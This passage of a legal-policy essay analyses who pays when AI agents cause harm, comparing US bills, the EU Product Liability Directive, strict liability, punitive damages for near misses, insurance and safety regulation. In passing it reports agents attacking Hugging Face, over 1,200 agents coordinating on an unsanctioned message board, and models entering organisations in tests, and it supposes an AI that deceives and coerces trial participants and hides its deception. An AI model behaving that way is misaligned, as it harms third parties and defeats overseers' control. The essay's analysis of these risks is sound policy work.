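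At the lower levels, the user risks being blamed as Vasquez was. An office manager who has to approve 300 actions a day will not read them all, and a rule that treats each click as control would blame the person least able to prevent a mistake. The Miami jury avoided that result by dividing the fault between Tesla and McGee.

As well as supervision, British law considers where a car will be driving itself. An authorisation has to specify the locations and circumstances, so a car can be self-driving on a motorway but not in a village. A grade for agents would similarly have to specify which accounts the agent may enter and what it may do there. Otherwise an agent that can only read the freight company's invoices would get the same grade as one that can erase a stranger's patient records.

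## What would a liability law written for AI change?

Grading agents by autonomy would help a court decide who was in control, but the court would still need a rule on who pays. Rossini (2026) says in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, told senators that existing law may leave some victims uncompensated and penalise the wrong companies, and that courts may be slow to respond because they deal with one case at a time.

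Legislators have produced four main texts:

- **The AI LEAD Act**, a Senate bill from 2025 by Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley.
- **The AI Agent Accountability Act**, which Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in autumn 2026.
- **The CLAIM Act**, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, released a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service.
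- **The EU's Product Liability Directive** of 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

None of the American texts had become law by early December 2026.

One example shows how much they differ. An agent deletes a stranger's folder and causes a $2 million loss. The developer had tested the model properly and the deployer had set sensible permissions, but the agent got in through a flaw in the storage software that nobody knew about. In one version, the stranger is a private person whose folder held the only key to her cryptocurrency savings. In the other, it is a market research company that would have to spend $2 million collecting its survey data again. (A court might reduce either award because the victim kept no backup, but the example ignores that.)

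### Who pays, and does care matter?

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, the main defendant is the developer. A victim could sue for careless design, a careless failure to warn, or a broken promise about the product. The fourth claim is strict liability, which makes the developer pay for harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

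A deployer that substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it is liable as a developer. Any other deployer can have the claim against it dismissed if the developer is in the case and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer is liable in its place and can then try to recover the money. This protects victims well, but it could make a small firm strictly liable for a model it cannot inspect.

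Bexis (2025), who blogs about drug and medical device litigation, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This omission probably matters little, because such claims fit AI models poorly.

Hawley and Murphy's bill is narrower. Stanciuc reported that it would make developers liable for not reasonably restricting their models' ability to hack, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* adds that the senators wanted liability to extend to users as well. Hawley had spoken of reckless design and reckless deployment. Failing to set reasonable limits sounds more like ordinary carelessness, which is easier to prove than recklessness, but a careful company would not be liable under either standard.

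According to Stanciuc, Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft is meant to help third parties sue.

The EU directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also counts as a manufacturer. A deployer that only uses an agent is not liable under the directive.

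Under both the directive and the AI LEAD Act, "strict" liability means that the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she still has to prove that the product was defective. A model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, goes further. The bill would declare developing, training and releasing the most advanced models abnormally dangerous, so victims would not have to prove a defect either. But this rule covers only catastrophic harm, so a $2 million deletion would not qualify.

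### Which losses count?

The AI LEAD Act's long list of harms includes financial and reputational injury as well as physical injury and property damage, so the economic loss rule would no longer block these claims. The physiotherapist would not have to argue that her records were property. The disadvantage is that one fault could lead to a huge number of claims. If a widely used agent stopped paying invoices for a day, every business that lost money as a result would have suffered a harm under the Act.

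The shorter European list covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Financial loss alone does not count. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately.

The physiotherapist would therefore get nothing under the directive, although she is a natural person, because her patient records are professional data. If the agent had also deleted her holiday photographs, she could claim for those. European legislators excluded professional data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, and businesses can often protect themselves through contracts and insurance. But she had no contract with the freight company, and a self-employed person may be no better insured than a consumer.

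The American bill has a similar gap, probably by accident. Its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes companies. But the section on who may sue lists only the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that "individual" in a statute on torture meant a human being, and a court would probably read this bill the same way. The physiotherapist could sue if she owned her records personally, but she might have no claim under the bill if her practice were a company and owned them. Congress could fix this by adding a few words.

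### What must the victim prove?

The AI LEAD Act would require a victim who claims careless design to identify a reasonable alternative design, unless the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable". But a court could infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects and this one was not caused solely by something else. A product that violated a safety regulation would automatically count as defective, though a developer that complied could still be held liable.

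The bill's definition of "design" is unusually helpful to victims because it includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". If a developer's agent deleted strangers' files, the developer could not defend itself by saying it had never designed the agent to do that.

In Europe, the victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in four steps:

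1. If the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it has.
2. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, once the victim shows that they are likely.
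4. The manufacturer can try to disprove whatever the court has presumed.

The first step would change little in American courts, which already order extensive disclosure before trial. The third would change more. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has pointed out that it can be hard to prove, or even recognize, that an AI system caused a harm. The AI LEAD Act has no general presumption for cases that are too complex to prove.

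### Which defences remain?

The main European defence, development risk, protects a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence, as Germany did for genetically modified products. The defence could matter a lot if an agent did something no agent had ever done, but it is weak when an agent deletes something it shouldn't, because developers already know this can happen. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

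A European manufacturer can also argue that the defect appeared only after it supplied the product. This argument fails if the defect came from the manufacturer's own update or from its failure to supply one needed for safety. This exception suits AI agents, whose developers often keep control of the model after selling access to it.

The AI LEAD Act would allow no development-risk defence to strict liability claims. A developer would not be strictly liable if a deployer's substantial modification was the only cause of the harm. The Future of Life Institute proposes abolishing the defence that an AI acted autonomously, as California has already done through AB 316.

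Congress could also add defences. Under the RISE Act, a Senate bill from 2025, a developer that published specified information about its product would be immune when a "learned professional" used it to serve a client, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Immunity makes some sense when a doctor checks an AI's diagnosis, but less if an accountant's AI agent deletes a stranger's records while working on a client's tax return, because the developer might be immune from the stranger's claim too, although the stranger never chose the accountant.

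### Can a contract or a state change the result?

A contract between a developer and a deployer doesn't bind third parties, so its terms mainly affect which company ends up paying. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use these terms to push liability onto smaller firms with little ability to test or fix the model. Its model product liability bill would void such terms. The AI LEAD Act would make terms unenforceable if they waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability, so companies could still divide costs fairly. The EU directive forbids contracts that exclude liability to victims.

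The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, so states could keep stronger protections. A 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would create similar claims against developers but seeks to preempt state regulatory frameworks for AI, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to make the law consistent, which is the best reason for a national rule. But a consistent rule does little for victims if it is weak, and a federal minimum would at least let states correct its mistakes.

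In the EU, by contrast, member states may not make their rules on defective products stricter or more lenient than the directive, except in a few ways the directive lists. Victims keep any negligence claims they have under national law.

The two texts also differ on whether they apply retroactively. Products already on the European market stay under the 1985 directive. The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Barnes & Thornburg raise reasonable concerns about fairness in a note on the bill. A strict rule can make future agents safer, but developers can't go back and redesign old ones or charge more for them.

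### The directive Europe abandoned

The European Commission proposed two liability laws on the same day in September 2022. One became the Product Liability Directive. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims sue careless developers and deployers under national law.

Under the second proposal, a victim still had to prove that the defendant had broken a duty of care and that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage. If it was reasonably likely that the defendant's carelessness had influenced what the AI did, the court would presume that it had, unless the defendant proved otherwise. This presumption applied to other systems than those the AI Act classes as high-risk, presumably including a tidying tool, only if the court found the influence excessively difficult to prove. For high-risk systems, courts could also order companies to disclose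 evidence.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Industry groups and some politicians had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made it unnecessary. The announcement came the same week that the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris, so critics suspected American pressure. The Commission denied this. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later argued that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because each country would have implemented it differently. That is a reasonable argument for a regulation, which applies directly in every country, but the Commission did not propose one instead.

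Abandoning the proposal hurt claimants most where the Product Liability Directive doesn't help them. The proposal would have covered claims by businesses as well as people, against deployers as well as developers, and for any kind of damage that national law recognised.

The presumption could have helped victims in cases where a precaution works only some of the time. In the earlier example, a developer carelessly omitted a check that would have stopped 40% of wrong deletions, and no victim could show that it would probably have stopped hers. Under the proposal, a court might have found a 40% chance "reasonably likely" and made the developer prove that the check would not have helped. But a developer with good statistics might have been able to prove this, since 60% of the deletions would have happened even with the check.

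### Who pays for the $2 million?

| Law | Private person recovers? | Company recovers? |
|---|---|---|
| Present US law | Probably not | Probably not |
| AI LEAD Act | Probably | Not under the Act |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No | No |
| CLAIM Act | Probably, if lost data counts as harm | Probably, on the same condition |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Probably | No |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | No | No |

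Under present US law, a negligence claim would fail because everyone was careful. In a product liability claim, the victim would have to show that the agent is a product, that deleting data is property damage, and that the design was defective. Showing a defect is nearly impossible in states that require proof of a reasonable alternative design, because a developer that took every reasonable precaution leaves the victim no such alternative to propose.

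The AI LEAD Act removes the first two obstacles for the private person, and perhaps the third. The bill applies the alternative-design requirement to the claim for careless design, but not to the strict claim, which requires a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". The bill doesn't define that phrase. It comes from the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of tort law, which used the consumer-expectation test, and she should win on that test. If judges required an alternative design for the strict claim as well, she would lose to a careful developer, and the strict claim would differ little from the claim for careless design. Congress could settle much future litigation by specifying which test applies.

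The Hawley–Murphy bill would not help either victim, because neither company was careless, let alone reckless. The bill is about hacking, so it may also not cover a deletion, although in this example the agent got in through a security flaw.

Trahan's approach makes the developer's care irrelevant, but it leaves open whether lost data counts as harm. If a statute made developers pay for "damage to property," both victims would still have to argue that data is property. A statute that expressly covers lost data, as the EU directive does, would avoid that dispute.

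In Europe, the private person has a good claim against the developer. An agent that deletes a stranger's files has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, and if so, the court would presume a defect. The flaw in the storage software would not reduce her compensation, since a manufacturer cannot pay less because someone else also contributed to the damage. The company cannot use the directive, and a claim for carelessness under national law would fail on these facts. The withdrawn directive would not have changed that, because it would have helped victims prove the effect of carelessness, and here there was no carelessness.

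### Should a careful developer have to pay?

The economic case for strict liability starts with the harm that remains after everyone has been careful. In the earlier monitoring example, that harm was $500,000 a year. Suppose researchers could develop a training method that would halve it, at a cost of $200,000 a year. Under negligence, no court would blame a developer for failing to invent something, so the developer would save nothing by funding the research. Under strict liability, it would save $250,000 a year in damages, or $50,000 after the cost of the research. The developer is the only company in the chain that can do this research, because deployers cannot retrain a model they rent.

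Strict liability also affects how much companies use a risky product. If an agent earns $10 a job and causes $15 of expected harm even when everyone is careful, society would be better off without it. A careful developer would still sell it under negligence but not under strict liability.

The Future of Life Institute calls proving negligence or defect an "impossible burden" when only a few laboratories know what choices were made about design, training and safety. That overstates the difficulty in ordinary accidents, where a missing confirmation step may be easy to point out. The claim is more convincing when the fault lies in training.

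**Open-weight developers.** Some developers publish their model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. Strict liability would be especially hard on them. In the earlier example, wrong deletions cost $600,000 per million jobs, or 60 cents a job. A developer that sells access can add that to its price, but one that gives the model away has no price to raise. It also cannot monitor users' computers or force users to install a safer version. It might stop publishing models, which would leave the market to fewer companies.

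The EU directive partly addresses this objection. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for it. The AI LEAD Act has no comparable exemption, and its definition of a developer is broad enough to include a student who publishes a scheduling tool. Congress could easily copy the European exemption, but it should not exempt every free model, because a large company may give one away to sell other services, and a victim loses just as much as if the model had been paid for.

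A single $2 million award could bankrupt a small AI developer but not a giant competitor. One reply is that an accident harms the victim just as much when a small company causes it, and the company could buy insurance. A more targeted reply is to limit strict liability to the largest developers, as the Future of Life Institute would, but that leaves out people harmed by smaller developers' models. As a compromise, the EU lets a manufacturer that uses a small company's software component agree not to reclaim compensation from that company. The victim keeps the same rights, and the larger company bears the cost.

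**Deployers' care.** Suppose a deployer can spend $400 a year reviewing its agent's permissions, which cuts the chance of a $2 million deletion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected saving is

(0.001 − 0.0005) × $2,000,000 = $1,000.

If only the developer pays for accidents, the deployer saves nothing by doing the review and will be tempted to skip it, even though it is clearly worthwhile. This is probably the best objection to putting all the liability on developers.

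Developers could respond by refusing risky permissions, charging careless customers more, or requiring deployers by contract to reimburse them for accidents caused by the deployer's carelessness. A law that voids every contract shifting liability would rule out these reimbursement terms. The AI LEAD Act's ban on "unreasonable" limits is therefore the better model, if courts allow reimbursement terms under it. Victims could still sue a careless deployer for negligence under state law, because the bill's special protection for deployers applies only to claims under the Act.

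The objections therefore count more against badly drafted strict liability than against the principle. A sensible version would let the stranger recover from a commercial developer without proving carelessness, and let the developer recover from a careless deployer. The deployer would then have a reason to spend the $400. The developer would bear the losses that nobody could have prevented with reasonable care, including the $2 million in this example. It would pass much of that cost to its customers through higher prices, which seems fairer than leaving the loss with a stranger who gained nothing from the agent.

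### Finding someone to sue

All of these claims assume that the victim knows whose agent deleted her folder. Some proposals address cases where she doesn't, without changing who must pay.

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Senator Mark Warner formally introduced the AI AGENT Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. A victim who saw only the traffic reaching its own computers would have had little idea who was behind it.

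Warner's bill is mainly about competition. The one-page summary from his office, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), emphasises giving people and businesses a real choice of agents. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), the earlier discussion draft also aimed at accountability. The parts useful to an accident victim are the requirements for documented authorisation and records, which could connect an agent to the person who sent it. But the deployer's records would help only if the storage provider had noted enough about the agent to trace it back to the deployer.

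A rule requiring an AI to reveal that it is an AI could warn a customer, but it is not enough for the physiotherapist, who needs the operator's name. California has had a rule of this kind since 2019, which bans using undisclosed bots to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint a permanent resident to receive legal papers before offering an AI system in the United States, and the Attorney General would keep a public register of these representatives. This would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but it would not ensure that the developer had money in the country to pay.

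Identification also affects safety. Suppose a developer is strictly liable for $2 million per deletion, but victims trace the agent in only a quarter of cases. The developer expects to pay

0.25 × $2,000,000 = $500,000

for each deletion, so it has too little reason to prevent them. If better identification raised the share to three-quarters, the expected payment would triple to $1.5 million without any change in the liability rule.

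## Can the threat of lawsuits prevent the largest harms?

Even if victims could trace every agent, no developer can pay more than it owns. An electronic person with $2 million in assets would have little reason to prevent a $50 million harm, and the same is true of an ordinary company when the harm exceeds its assets. Lawyers call such defendants judgment-proof, and this problem is one of the main arguments for acting before harm occurs.

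### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits and regulation purely as ways to reduce accidents. He identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than regulation when companies know more than officials do, because each company can weigh its own risks and precautions. AI developers know more about their models than any agency does. For the largest risks, though, nobody knows much, and governments know some things that companies don't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that no private evaluator could reproduce classified tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

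Whether a business can pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the harm. Almost any business could compensate the physiotherapist, but few could pay for a national power failure.

The chance of being sued is often low, sometimes because victims don't notice what happened. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered during tests had not noticed until the company told them. Victims may also lose too little to sue individually. If an agent overcharges a million people by $3 each, the harm is $3 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $3 unless a court lets the victims sue as a group.

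Liability is usually cheaper to run than inspection, because courts spend money only after an accident, while inspectors also visit companies that would never have had one. If a million businesses use AI agents and a yearly inspection costs $5,000, inspecting them all would cost $5 billion a year. Inspecting six leading developers at $20 million each would cost only $120 million.

So liability looks better for the freight company's ordinary mishaps, and regulation looks better for the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe. Shavell thought existing law roughly followed this pattern, with lawsuits governing everyday accidents and direct controls governing hazards to health and the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), argued that using both is often better than relying on either alone, because regulators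 lack knowledge and defendants sometimes escape paying.

### A precaution that doesn't pay

Suppose a company worth $1 billion faces a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. A $20 million precaution would halve that chance. Society would gain

(0.01 − 0.005) × $10 billion = $50 million

a year, so the precaution is clearly worthwhile. But the company can lose only the $1 billion it has, so its own gain is

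(0.01 − 0.005) × $1 billion = $5 million.

A company worth $1 billion will not spend $20 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a bankrupting disaster by 0.5 percentage points, because the precaution saves it only $5 million in expected losses. The company would need to be worth $4 billion ($20 million divided by 0.005) before the threat of a lawsuit justified the precaution. Strict liability doesn't help, because the company can't pay more than it is worth, whether or not the victims have to prove fault.

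Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, cites Shavell's general model of a company whose assets, *y*, are less than the harm it could cause, *h*. If the company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*. The total expected cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, but the company minimises *x + p(x)y* because it can't lose more than its assets. It stops spending when −*p′(x)y* = 1, the point at which another dollar of care would reduce its expected damages by one dollar. It should continue until −*p′(x)h* = 1. If doubling the spending always halves the probability, the best amount to spend is proportional to the square root of the loss, so a company that can pay a tenth of the harm would spend about 32% of what it should.

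Kovac concludes that the answer has to be safety regulation in advance, but that is too hasty for the biggest companies. Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion over harm to children, so at least one AI developer could pay a $10 billion judgment. Inability to pay is most serious for smaller developers and for disasters that no company could pay for, such as Gabriel Weil's example in Noema of an AI system that kills a million people.

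### Weil's charge for near misses

Weil would make companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. When a smaller accident reveals a flaw that could cause a much larger one, he would add punitive damages, on top of the victim's compensation, to cover the risk of a disaster for which nobody could collect damages.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer presumably believed the system was safe, or it would not have released it. Society was lucky to discover the deception through a few lawsuits, because a system willing to wait might have hidden its deception until it could do far more damage.

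A victim's share of the punitive damages would be

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>).

N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for. C<sub>P</sub> is this victim's ordinary compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensation expected for all victims of compensable harm. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the chance of disaster, E<sub>P</sub> is 1, and if they cut the chance of disaster by only 10%, it is 0.2. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

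In the example above, the company could pay $1 billion of a $10 billion harm, so N is 1% of the other $9 billion, or $90 million a year. Suppose its agents also cause five smaller accidents a year, each costing $2 million and equally closely related to the larger risk. Each victim would receive $2 million in compensation plus

$90 million × ($2 million ÷ $10 million) × 1 = $18 million.

The precaution would now halve N and save the company $45 million in punitive damages, on top of the $5 million it would have saved anyway. The total of $50 million equals society's gain, so the company would spend the $20 million.

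The physiotherapist would probably get much less than $18 million. E<sub>P</sub> would be low in her case, because a recoverable bin would have saved her records without making the model any less likely to cause a disaster.

Weil wants juries to estimate N as a reasonable person would have done when the company trained or released the system. Experts would list the ways it could cause a catastrophe, then test whether the model was capable of each and how likely it was to try. This is much harder than working out somebody's medical bills. The amounts are also enormous. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people comes to

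0.000001 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion,

which would itself bankrupt most developers. Weil would therefore add strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

### Objections to the proposal

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) raises four objections to the proposal. It may violate the constitutional right to due process, suitable smaller accidents may be hard to find, juries' estimates will vary wildly, and companies may find good lawyers a better investment than safety.

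The constitutional objection is probably the most serious. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The $18 million award is nine times the compensation, just below that range, but if the company had caused half as many smaller accidents, each award would be 18 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and Weil's damages would charge a company for harm to outsiders that hasn't even happened.

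Weil has identified other gaps. In the comments on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agreed that companies might learn to eliminate the small, revealing accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He relies on the E<sub>P</sub> term to limit this. He also accepted, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that his method works poorly if a disaster is likely to come without any smaller accident first. It also cannot make a leading developer pay for provoking its rivals to hurry.

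In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the idea that tort law should be only a stopgap until regulators act. He argues that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks for people who have no say in them. That is a good reason to keep liability, but it doesn't show that liability is enough when the developer can't pay.

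Trout would charge developers for the same risk through a compulsory government programme. Before each large training run, the developer would pay a fee based on the estimated chance of an uninsurable disaster. In the example, a fair fee would be $90 million a year, or $45 million with the precaution. The developer would have the same incentive as under Weil's proposal, but nobody would have to wait for an accident or persuade a jury.

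The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. The Bayesian Truth Serum would pay respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, which under certain conditions makes honesty the best strategy. To stop developers from understating their own risks, the government could ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Even honest answers can be wrong, though, and experts may have no good basis for estimating the risk of a disaster that has never happened. The government, like a company, would also be unable to pay for human extinction.

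### Will anyone insure AI?

If insurance were compulsory, taking the precaution would lower the premium, as it would for an electronic person, but only if insurers were willing to sell $10 billion of cover. In 2026 they were becoming less willing to sell such cover.

For years, ordinary business insurance policies covered many AI accidents because they never mentioned AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected those policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far. Since January 2026, new standard wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The definition of generative AI includes any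 trained system that can create text or code, so it covers both a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that deletes files.

PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers all asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, and it puts the approval rate above 80%. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* puts it at just over 41%, with fewer than 1% of filings rejected. Many filings in the second count were presumably still pending. Both counts suggest that regulators rarely refuse these requests.

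The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries about the effect on businesses that want to use AI. These exclusions also hurt victims. If the freight company is small and its policy excludes AI, the physiotherapist could win her case and still collect very little.

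Some specialist firms sell AI cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports that one of them, Armilla, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits available at $50 million, which is 0.5% of the harm in the example. They think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on standards. Their lead author has a commercial interest in the idea because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but their account of the obstacles is candid. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time.

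An insurance mandate of $10 billion works as a ban if nobody sells that much cover. Requiring only the $50 million that insurers will sell leaves most of the original problem unsolved.

### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar choice over nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and utilities would not build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee, and Congress later replaced most of the guarantee with an industry pool. The system now has three layers:

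1. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of harm from an accident.
2. All reactor operators contribute to a pool of about $13 billion, by the estimate of Trout and colleagues. They pay into it only after an accident, wherever it happens.
3. Above that, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims.

The second layer is the most interesting for AI because every operator stands to lose money if another is careless, so operators have reason to inspect one another. Dattani and two colleagues at an underwriting firm proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that leading AI companies jointly own an insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents.

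The American nuclear industry has more than 90 reactors to share the cost. If six AI developers had to fund a $13 billion pool, each would owe

$13 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $2.2 billion.

Google could afford that, but a newer company might not. The six companies also compete directly with each other, and an insurer they own could set standards that keep other companies out of the market.

Two other features transfer badly to AI. The limit on liability brings back the judgment-proof problem, since operators gain nothing by preventing harm above the limit. The government also charged plants a fee for its guarantee, but Trout notes that the fee was a fixed multiple of a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that parties may dispute what counts as an "AI incident". Unlike an accident at a known nuclear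 plant, a slow series of errors by thousands of AI agents may have no obvious start or location.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that insurers can make regulation easier by helping to measure risks and develop safer designs. It doesn't present insurance as a full replacement for regulation.

### Which safety duties are binding?

A regulator can order the $20 million precaution whether or not the company could pay for the disaster. It can also demand information before anyone is hurt. But it has to know how well the precaution works. If officials wrongly believed it would cut the risk by a tenth instead of half, they would value it at $10 million a year and not require it.

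In early December 2026 few of the prominent AI safety measures could force a company to take a particular precaution.

| Measure | Main requirements | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted, applies from January 2027 |
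| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models, assess and reduce the largest risks | Binding since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams, outside auditors | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Federal evaluations, power to block dangerous models | Not law |

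The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train the models that use the most computing power. Each developer must write a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Because developers write their own frameworks, they can write vague ones that are easy to obey. Breaking a framework can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small fraction of the cost of the precaution in the example.

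The reporting duty covers a developer's loss of control of a model only if somebody is killed or injured, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. It is therefore debatable whether an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would qualify. The RAISE Act creates an oversight office in New York's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

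Anthropic wanted California to go further. Rozen (2026) reported in *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI* that the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that officials should be able to ask a court to block the release of a risky model.

The EU's rules have more force. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

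The postponed duties concern uses such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, so they would not have applied to a tidying tool even without the delay. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates.

The White House accord that AI executives signed in September now has deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The accord is still voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

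The three main federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The revised FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan, the sponsor of the CLAIM Act, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is the only one of the three described as combining advance regulation with a new legal claim for victims.

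A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with emergencies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model, for example after the model had caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Penalties for disobeying could reach $20 million a day, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). At that rate, disobeying for one day would cost a company as much as a year of the precaution in the example.

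### How safety rules affect lawsuits

If a defendant broke a safety rule, that can help a victim prove negligence. In many American states, courts treat the violation as negligence in itself if the rule was meant to protect that kind of person from that kind of harm. In other states, the violation is only evidence of negligence. The rule's purpose decided an English case from 1874, in which a shipowner had not installed the pens that the law required for animals, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The plaintiff lost because Parliament had required pens to prevent disease, not drowning. The physiotherapist would face a similar problem if she relied on SB 53, because that law is about catastrophes.

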